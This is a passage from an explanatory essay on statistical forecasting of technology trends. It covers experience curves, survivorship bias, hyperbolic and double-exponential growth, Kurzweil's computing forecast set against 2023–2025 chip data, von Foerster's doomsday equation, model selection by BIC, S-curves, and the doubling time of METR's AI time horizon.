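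Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to technology. The OPIS benchmark stood at 11.5 cents on 20 January 2026, after rising more than 30% in about five weeks, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). China had announced that it would withdraw a 9% export tax rebate in April, and buyers rushed to secure modules before the deadline, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026). The jump was nearly twice the size of a typical annual shock. A random-walk forecast started from the December price would have been about a quarter lower than one started from the January price.

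### Progress with time or progress with production

A trend in calendar time leaves open why costs fall. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed, from the costs of building aeroplanes, that they fall with experience. Under *Wright's law*, every doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. If *x* is cumulative production and *B* and *w* are constants,

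cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

In this literature, "Moore's law" means the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, at whatever rate. Moore's own forecast was only about chips.

Nagy and colleagues compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. Of the four others, one tied cost to annual production to capture economies of scale, one was Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two were combinations. For each law and each date, they fitted a regression to the data available up to then and forecast the later costs. They dropped the combination that used both time and cumulative production because it forecast badly despite having fitted the past well. The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors.

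The researchers modelled the square root of each error, measured in powers of ten, as a linear function of the forecast horizon. The intercepts lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028 a year. A typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind, with a borderline statistically significant disadvantage at long horizons. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than those between laws, so knowing how erratic a technology has been matters more than picking the right formula. In their review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, which covers 25 studies of trend extrapolation, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) likewise observe that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

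Why should time and experience predict equally well? The economist Devendra Sahal had given the answer in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, every year contains the same number of production doublings, so a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. With cost falling at a rate *μ* and cumulative production growing at a rate *g*, both in logarithms, Wright's exponent must be

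***w* = *μ* / *g***

Nagy and colleagues measured the three quantities separately and found that this equality held approximately for nearly all their technologies. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that prices had fallen at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio, 0.381, is close to their direct estimate of *w*, 0.380, which means a price cut of 23% for each doubling of cumulative production. Their solar forecasts from the two laws were almost identical.

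Lafond and colleagues also recast Wright's law as a random walk, in which each year's change in cost depends on that year's growth in cumulative production plus a shock that persists. On 51 technologies, this version was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary random walk with drift, even though they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. They attributed the similar accuracy to the smoothness of cumulative production. A bad year for sales barely changes a total built up over decades, so the total grows fairly steadily over time.

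Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved from 0.318 to 0.159 a year, prices under Moore's law would still fall at 0.121 a year and reach a tenth of their present level in 19 years. Under Wright's law, prices would fall half as fast and take 38 years to reach that level. The historical data cannot be used to determine which law is right, because they contain few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially.

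A fit of cost against production cannot show that production causes the fall in cost. Cheaper goods sell better, so falling costs may also raise production, and Lafond and colleagues cite work that found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. Whether production lowers costs is the central question for a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, because if Wright's law is causal, a subsidy that raises production makes panels cheaper. Someone who only wants a date, and expects production to keep growing as before, can extrapolate the trend in cost over time without also forecasting production.

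### Technologies missing from the record

All three studies used technologies with long published cost series. People publish such series most readily for products that succeeded, and many of the series came from earlier work on experience curves. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which rules out anything that failed early or never reached the market. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample probably has a strong bias toward successful technologies.

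Farmer and Lafond also removed the 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 13% a year in their data. They tested each complete series for improvement, so the selection used information that nobody had at the dates of the hindcasts. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond mention that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

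The surviving sample is also lopsided. Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of those series come from a book published in 1972. Hindcasts on those series end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of making many of the chemicals. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they discarded a random half of the technologies. This shows that no small group of technologies accounts for the findings, but it can't reveal a bias that every half shares.

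This probably makes the published errors too small for a new technology, mainly in the direction of slower progress. The formula describes how far costs strayed from trend among technologies that, in hindsight, kept improving. A forecaster with five good years of data on a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will keep improving, and should allow some extra probability for a stall or a reversal, though the data don't show how much.

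### The window, the outliers and the residuals

When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. They concluded that the longest available window was best, though fewer than a third of their technologies had enough data to test windows longer than 16. A shorter window is better when the trend has a known break. In 1975 Moore had engineering reasons to expect slower growth, and averaging the earlier, faster years into the drift would have obscured the slowdown. Cutting the window from 20 changes to 5 raises the ten-year error from 3.9 to 5.5 times the typical yearly shock, but this is acceptable if the dropped data describe a process that no longer operates. Over very long spans the exponential may itself be the wrong curve, as long-run data on computing suggest.

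The estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last values in the window, so an error in either one changes the slope of the forecast. An error in the last value also shifts the whole forecast, because the forecast starts there. Checking both values against a second source can catch such errors, and refitting with a window that begins or ends a year earlier shows how far the crossing date moves.

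How to treat an outlier depends on its cause. The forecaster should correct misprints and changes of definition, which are faults in the record. Shortages, trade disputes and failed product generations are real shocks that will recur, so they should stay in the data. In the series at the start of this section, deleting the flat final year leaves four perfect doublings. The estimated drift rises from 0.8 to 1 and the estimated *K* falls to zero, which gives forecasts for every future year an estimated error of zero. Farmer and Lafond kept the years in which trends had visibly broken, so their errors include the effect of such breaks.

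Forecasters often take the margin of error from the residuals, the gaps between the past values and the fitted line. This nearly always makes the margin too narrow. Least squares fits the line as closely as possible to the past values, so future values will usually fall farther from it. Residuals also omit the effect of a wrong slope, which is small within the fitted period and grows steadily beyond it. And if shocks persist, a line through the middle of the past values can leave modest residuals even though the series may later drift far from it. Lafond and colleagues found a standard warning sign of this problem in about half of their technologies when they fitted Wright's law as a regression on levels.

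In the six-year series, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.35 doublings. Using that as the margin for a ten-year forecast implies a typical error of a factor of 1.3. The random walk gives 2.4 doublings, or a factor of 5.5, and correcting for autocorrelation would widen that margin further. A forecaster with a longer series can check which figure is more accurate by hindcasting, which means forecasting the last ten years from only the earlier data and measuring the error.

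## Fitting a curve that grows faster than an exponential

When a series curves upward on a logarithmic scale, its growth rate (the yearly increase as a share of the current level) has been rising. To extend the series, a forecaster has to assume how the growth rate will keep rising, which amounts to a claim about what drives it.

### What each curve assumes

Write *W* for the measure and d*W*/d*t* for the speed at which it increases. Exponential growth, with its constant growth rate *g*, is the case in which the speed is proportional to the level:

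d*W*/d*t* = *gW*

A double exponential results if something outside the technology, such as a research budget, raises the growth rate by a fixed percentage every year. If *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start and *c* is the rate at which it rises, then

d*W*/d*t* = *g*₀e^(*ct*) × *W*

and the solution is

***W*(*t*) = *W*₀ × exp[(*g*₀/*c*) × (e^(*ct*) − 1)]**

The budget grows with the calendar, whatever state the technology is in.

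In hyperbolic growth, the technology drives its own growth rate. Better tools speed up the making of still better tools, so the growth rate depends on the level already reached:

d*W*/d*t* = *bW*^*a*, with *a* > 1

The growth rate is now *b* × *W*^(*a* − 1), which rises with *W*. Dividing both sides by *W*^*a* and integrating gives

***W*(*t*) = *W*₀ / [1 − (*a* − 1)*g*₀*t*]^(1/(*a* − 1))**

The bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/((*a* − 1)*g*₀), and *W* becomes infinite at that point. If *a* is 2 and the measure is growing by 2% a year, that happens in 50 years. If *a* is 1.1, it takes 500 years. If *a* is exactly 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential and never becomes infinite.

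The strength of the feedback determines whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time. If the relative growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, so that d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W* ln *W*, the solution is again a double exponential, which stays finite at any given date.

### Doublings that each take less time

A forecaster can also specify an accelerating curve without a differential equation, by saying that the first doubling takes a time *T*₀ and every later one takes a fixed fraction *α* less than the one before. The second doubling then takes *T*₀(1 − *α*), the third *T*₀(1 − *α*)², and so on. These times form a geometric series, and the first *n* of them add up to

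***t* = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*) / *α***

As *n* grows, (1 − *α*)^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *T*₀/*α*, which is when the curve becomes infinite.

Solving for *n* and putting the result into *N*₀ × 2^*n* gives the level at time *t*:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ / (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^*k*, where *k* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *α*)

This is the hyperbolic formula in other symbols, with *a* = 1 + 1/*k*. An *α* of 10% corresponds to *k* = 6.6 and *a* = 1.15. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is therefore also assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that the rate of progress is proportional to the current level raised to the power 1.15.

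*T*₀/*α* does not depend on the starting level. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, points this out about a forecast of AI time horizons in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *α* is 10%. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and the milestone were a trillion years, the curve would still cross it before the end of 2029.

The table gives the wait for a milestone in multiples of the first doubling time.

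| Doublings to the milestone | Exponential (*α* = 0) | *α* = 5% | *α* = 10% | *α* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 17.4 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Infinitely many | never | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Moving the milestone from 20 doublings away to 40 doubles the wait on an exponential, but adds only about an eighth when *α* = 10%. An error in *α* changes the wait far more. For a milestone 20 doublings away, the wait is 4.9 times as long as the first doubling if *α* is 20%, and 12.8 times as long if it is 5%. Because *T*₀ and *α* nearly determine the date on such a curve, arguing over the milestone level is mostly wasted effort.

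So the forecaster needs a reason for the choice of *α*. In the AI forecast that titotal criticised, the reason was that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about half as hard as going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones, because it requires fewer new skills. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so "half as hard" matches an *α* of 10%. titotal doubted the premise because an AI has far more tutorials and worked examples to learn from for short tasks than for long ones.

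### Kurzweil's derivation

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known double-exponential forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward. From 1910 to 1950, the speed that a given sum could buy took about three years to double. The doubling time then fell to two years for the period from 1950 to 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

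*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives a curve of this shape. The derivation begins with two assumptions. The computing power that a dollar buys, *V*, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *W*. And knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, because engineers use existing computers to design new ones. With *c*₁ and *c*₂ as constants,

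*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is only exponential growth. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil brought in the resources that the world devotes to computing, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially as well: *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). The speed at which knowledge grows then depends on the resources as well as on what each dollar buys:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*) × *W*

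This is the double-exponential equation, with *c*₄ as the rate at which the growth rate rises.

The shape of the curve depends heavily on the assumption about *N*. If spending on computing stopped growing, *N* would be constant and the curve would go back to a plain exponential. If spending rose in proportion to computing power, because better computers attract more money, *N* would be proportional to *W*. Then d*W*/d*t* would be proportional to *W*², and *W* would again become infinite at a finite time.

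Kurzweil considered equations of the form d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a* but rejected them. He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thought the data matched a double exponential. He also derived a double exponential from the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had valued a network of *n* users at *n*², but Kurzweil thought *n* log *n* more realistic, since doubling the internet does not double its value to each user. A feedback term of *W* log *W* gives a double exponential, while *W*² gives a hyperbola.

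His argument from finite resources doesn't justify choosing a double exponential over a hyperbola. Finite matter and energy also rule out a double exponential that goes on forever, and a hyperbola could still describe the years before any limit takes hold. Only the fit to the data can therefore support his choice.

### The fitted formula and its dates

Kurzweil's fit to the twentieth-century machines was

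**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

In 1900 the power of 3.4 is 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2% a year. The doubling time on this curve averages 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, and falls to 1.2 years by 2000. These values are close to the figures he read off his chart.

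Kurzweil took 10^16 calculations per second as the capacity of one human brain and 10^26 as that of ten billion brains, or the whole human race. He expected $1,000 to buy the first in 2023 and the second in 2049. The exponent on his curve is 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11 = 16.03 for 2023 and 6 × 3.4^1.49 − 11 = 26.16 for 2049. His third date, 2037, is for one brain's capacity at one cent, which is equivalent to 10^21 calculations per second for $1,000.

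The constants in the formula do not match the mechanism meant to explain it. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate is proportional to the resources *N*, so if the growth rate rose 3.4-fold in a century, the resources did too. The appendix puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean that the world spent around $300 billion on computing in 1905, decades before the first electronic computer. The derivation gives a reason for the growth rate to rise, but Kurzweil got the size of the rise by fitting a curve to the machines.

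The table shows how much the bend matters by comparing the formula with three other curves that pass through the same point in 2000. The first is an exponential that keeps the formula's growth rate for that year. The second is a hyperbola whose growth rate is also rising at the same pace as the formula's in 2000. The third is an exponential at the average growth rate for the whole century.

| Curve from 2000 onward | Reaches 10^16 | Reaches 10^26 |
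|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, infinite in about 2082 | 2023 | 2045 |
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2049 |
| Exponential, doubling every 1.2 years | 2026 | 2066 |
| Exponential, doubling every 2.1 years | 2046 | 2115 |

The first three curves agree within four years on the nearer milestone and differ by 21 years on the farther one. If an exponential and a double exponential start with the same level and growth rate, the gap between them in doublings is at first about

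½ × (doublings per year) × (yearly rise in the growth rate) × (years)²

Here that is ½ × 0.83 × 0.0122 × *t*², so the two curves take about 14 years to differ by a factor of two. After 28 years, the gap is more than four doublings. For a milestone a decade off, a forecaster therefore doesn't need to choose between the curves, provided the current growth rate is right. The last row instead uses the average rate over a century in which growth sped up, and this error puts the nearer milestone 20 years later than the current rate does.

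The bend also makes the forecast date less sensitive to the milestone level. According to the appendix, simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more than Kurzweil assumed. This higher level delays the one-brain date by eight years on his formula, from 2023 to 2031, and by twelve years on the exponential with a 1.2-year doubling time.

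Kurzweil has used more than one curve. Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article under his name, predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2020 and of all human brains by 2055. Going from one brain to ten billion takes 33 doublings, so these dates imply a constant doubling time of about a year. The first date is three years earlier than the formula's, and the second is six years later.

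### The forecast for 2023 against the chips on sale

Whether the 2023 date was right depends on what counts as a calculation. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make each operation cheaper but less exact. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits and notes that AI training typically uses lower precision, which is faster. Low precision is the fairer test because Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onward assumed the kind of calculation a neural network needs, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's.

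The research group Epoch AI has measured how much computing power buyers of AI chips got per dollar in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that it can average chips with different precisions. The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Dividing by eight and multiplying by 1,000 gives 8-bit operations per second per $1,000.

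| Operations per second per $1,000 | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| Exponential, doubling every 1.2 years from 2000 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^15 |
| Exponential, doubling every 2.1 years from 2000 | 5 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| Average AI chip bought, at 8 bits | 7 × 10^13 | 1.75 × 10^14 |
| Average AI chip bought, at 16 bits | 3.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^13 |

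At 8 bits, the formula was about 170 times too high in early 2023 and 570 times too high at the end of 2025. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that Kurzweil's own later data also fell two orders of magnitude short in 2023. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data, reaches 4.5 × 10^14 at 8 bits, based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

The forecast would still miss under other assumptions. Epoch AI uses 2025 dollars. If Kurzweil used year-2000 dollars, each of which bought nearly twice as much, adjusting for inflation would almost halve the gap. But Epoch AI also uses peak speeds from specification sheets and leaves out the server around the chip, and both choices overstate how much computing a dollar buys.

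In early 2023, the average AI chip offered what the formula, published 22 years earlier, had predicted for 2016. That is a miss of two orders of magnitude, which is easy to overlook on a chart that runs from 10^−5 to 10^26. The lag had grown from seven years to eight and a half by the end of 2025, because the hardware was improving too slowly. The formula requires a doubling every 11 months by this point, but Epoch AI found one every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 2.3. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives 1.7. Even the fast end of the interval is slower than the formula's 1.2 years for 2000, so growth has slowed since then instead of speeding up as the formula predicted.

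The slowdown began well before 2023. AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century. That is a doubling time of 1.2 years, which exactly matches the formula's rate for 2000. In figures up to 2017, a tenfold gain was taking 10 to 16 years for the cheapest hardware for 32-bit calculations. Kurzweil's formula described the recent past well, but the trend changed after he fitted it.

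His defenders can reasonably reply that Epoch AI's measure gives no credit for using fewer bits, even though users who don't need the extra precision benefit from dropping it. Someone who counted 16-bit operations in 2023 and 4-bit operations in 2025 would find a tenfold improvement in under three years, or a doubling every ten months, which is about what the formula requires. But this cannot go on for long, because precision can be halved only twice more, from four bits to one. Epoch AI also found that price-performance grows in spurts. It was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over, so three years of data leave some doubt about the underlying rate.

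If the 1.7-year doubling time holds, the average chip will reach 10^16 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 in about 2035, and 10^26 in about 2092. These dates are 12 and 43 years later than Kurzweil's.

### World population and 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast had a date that passed last month. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

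*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The formula becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The three engineers, at the University of Illinois, proposed a mechanism. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. The engineers therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population. Willms writes their equation as d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1+*k*), with *k* close to 1, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The exponent is then about 2, so each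 doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

The fit was good, with a typical deviation of 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years. They also remarked that they were extending their data by only 4%, which is true in calendar years. But by their formula, the population had doubled about five times in the period covered by the data and would double infinitely many times in the extension.

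The forecast did well for three decades. In 1960 the world had roughly three billion people and the formula gave 2.8 billion. Willms found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. The formula then quickly overshot the population, giving 8.3 billion for 2004, 27 billion for 2020 and about two trillion for a month before doomsday. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the actual population that month at around 8.3 billion.

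The data stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. According to James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, the average per woman fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 now. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for making no allowance for people choosing smaller families. That is a fair criticism of the equation but less fair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady and says this would take families of just over two children. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed in the date and wanted people to act before finite resources stopped growth for them.

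The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a break in the feedback between population and technology. More people had produced more technology, which supported still more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s. The slowdown was hard to see in the total population for about thirty years, partly because the population had started above the curve. It showed much earlier in the growth rate. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994, but it has grown by an average of about 1.2% a year since 1993.

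## Choosing between curves that fit the past equally well

Von Foerster's curve matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7%, but failed within a few decades. A good fit is weak evidence for a curve because very different curves can fit the same past values almost equally well. They can be hard to tell apart even with long records, as in computing.

### Six records of information technology

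Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, asked whether progress in computing had been exponential. They used six series from a database compiled by H. Koh and C. L. Magee. Two measure data storage, per unit of volume and per dollar. The other four measure the speed of communication and the speed of calculation, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and the equipment ranges from punch cards and mechanical calculators to optical cable and supercomputers. Each series includes only values that set a new record.

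Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale to each series. Nagy and colleagues found that the points bent away from those lines and that neighbouring errors resembled each other. They therefore fitted a more flexible curve:

***y*(*t*) = [1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*)]^(1/*λ*)**

Here *α* sets the height of the curve, *β* its speed and *λ* its shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the formula turns into an exponential, so testing for an exponential means testing whether *λ* could be zero. A positive *λ* gives growth slower than exponential. A negative *λ* gives hyperbolic growth, with 1 − *λ* as the exponent *a* in the growth equation d*W*/d*t* = *bW*^*a*. Nagy and colleagues also allowed errors to persist for a time, which makes the test stricter because a long spell above the exponential line no longer counts as many separate pieces of evidence against an exponential.

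In all six series *λ* was negative by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected the exponential every time.

The same curves gave dates at which each measure would become infinite, but the dates were too uncertain to use. On such a curve, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |*λ*| years every year and reaches zero at the infinity date. If the doubling time is now two years, it reaches zero in 29 years when *λ* is −0.1 and in 58 years when *λ* is −0.05. The two curves would be hard to tell apart on a chart of the past.

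Nagy and colleagues then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential, which grows at one rate up to a break year and at another afterwards. The economist William Nordhaus had already seen a major break in computing speeds around the Second World War. But someone who picks the segments by eye can support almost any account of the data, so Nagy and colleagues estimated the break year as part of the fit.

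### What an information criterion can decide

A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can bend closer to the data, so the closest fit is not automatically the best. To rank the curves, Nagy and colleagues used the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

**BIC = *k* × ln(*n*) − 2 × ln(*L*)**

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the fitted curve. A lower BIC is better. An extra parameter adds ln(*n*) to the score, so it lowers the BIC only if it makes the data more than √*n* times as likely. For a series of 25 points, one extra parameter must make the data more than 5 times as likely, and two must make them more than 25 times as likely. The older Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter whatever the number of data points, which requires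 a factor of only about 2.7. Nagy and colleagues tried both criteria and got similar results.

| Curve | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected in all six series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | The standard of comparison for the next two |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse BIC than the hyperbola in four series |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbola in five series |

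Of the three faster curves, the two-piece exponential ranked first and the double exponential last, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to choose between them. As a rough guide, a BIC difference of 2 means that the data favour the better curve by 2.7 to 1, and a few new records could easily reverse that ranking.

The BIC also scores each curve on the same data used to fit it, and over that period all the curves ran close together. They diverge only in the future, where there are no data yet to compare them with. Counting parameters can also understate a curve's flexibility, because a break year counts as one parameter even though the fitting procedure can try every year in the record. Finally, the BIC can rank only the curves on the list, and none of the four could speed up for a century and then slow down, which is roughly what computing per dollar has done.

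### What the choice costs

Suppose the first doubling of some measure takes a year. The table shows how many years it takes to reach a milestone if each later doubling is 5% shorter than the one before, the same length, or 5% longer.

| Doublings to the milestone | Each 5% shorter | Same length | Each 5% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 20 | 33 |
| 30 | 15.7 | 30 | 66 |

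For a thousandfold gain, which is ten doublings, the choice of curve moves the date by two or three years. For a billionfold gain, which is thirty doublings, the slowest and fastest curves give dates half a century apart. A gradual slowdown delays that milestone by 36 years, while an equally gradual acceleration brings it forward by only 14.

Five years of data would barely help a forecaster tell which column applies. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can stay within about 7% of the accelerating curve for those five years, and another can stay within 5% of the slowing one. Few measures of technology are accurate enough to detect differences that small.

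### S-curves

Growth that slows down usually does so because it is approaching a limit. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

***N*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))**

*C* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate, and *m* is the date of the midpoint, when the measure reaches half the ceiling. The midpoint is also the inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink.

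Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, and the formula is almost exactly

*N*(*t*) ≈ *C*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling *C*, growth rate *r* and midpoint *m* is nearly indistinguishable from ordinary exponential growth. Early data can pin down *r* and the product *C*e^(−*rm*), but not *C* and *m* separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later hardly changes the early part of the curve. A ceiling about a thousand times higher, with the midpoint ten doubling times later, fits about as well.

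The ceiling shows up in the data only gradually. An S-curve is below its original exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. Measurement errors of 20% would therefore hide the ceiling until the measure reaches about a fifth of it, when the midpoint is little more than one doubling away.

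Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fitted both an S-curve and an exponential to a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil had used the same list to argue for runaway progress. Modis treated all the milestones as equally important and assumed that the complexity each one added was inversely proportional to the wait for the next. A forecast of the complexity added by a future milestone can then be converted into a date.

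| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The two forecasts for the next milestone differ by 24 years, and those for the fifth differ by almost 500. Modis's exponential is a function of the milestone number instead of the calendar date, so each wait between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. In calendar time, this is hyperbolic growth, with infinitely many milestones by about 2022.

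Modis argues that the S-curve has won because none of the five milestones due by 2021 on the exponential curve has occurred. That counts heavily against the exponential if one accepts his judgement that nothing since the 1990s compares with the internet or nuclear energy. It supports the S-curve much less strongly because, by his own account, the two curves fitted the past comparably well except at the most recent point, so the choice between them depended mostly on that point. The S-curve fit also put the present at 50.1% of the ceiling, when the data are only starting to show a ceiling. And people may need decades to agree that an event was a break in history, so any list of milestones may be missing recent ones.

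### How fast the AI time horizon is growing

The same problem is central to a current dispute about AI. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the fit.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and found that the rate since 2023 was within 11% of the long-run rate. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. METR's January 2026 revision gave several figures.

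| Models included in METR's January 2026 fit | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The 196-day figure for the revised tasks also relies on old measurements for the earliest models. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

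Errors in the human task times don't explain these differences well, since they changed the doubling time by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The disagreement is about which period to use and which curve to fit to it, and there are four main interpretations.

The simplest curve is a single exponential since 2019, with every faster stretch attributed to noise. This was still plausible on the original tasks in January, because the interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days. On the revised tasks, the interval excluded it. Some of the apparent speed-up could come from tasks between two and thirty minutes long, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rose. But growth stayed fast above thirty minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, has one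 of about twelve. That is 3.6 doublings in a year, or one every three and a half months. Opus 4.6's interval is very wide, but its ends give doubling times of two and five months, both still shorter than seven months.

A second reading is that growth switched to a faster exponential around 2024. A plausible cause is training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released its first model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other companies soon adopted the technique. If that training explains the change, the faster rate may not last, because companies can quickly multiply spending on a new stage of training only while it is a small part of the budget.

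A third reading is that growth is speeding up continuously because AI does more and more of the work of AI research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's assessment of Anthropic found the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The measure was an internal index that combines many benchmarks, not the time horizon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had been too cautious, since less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

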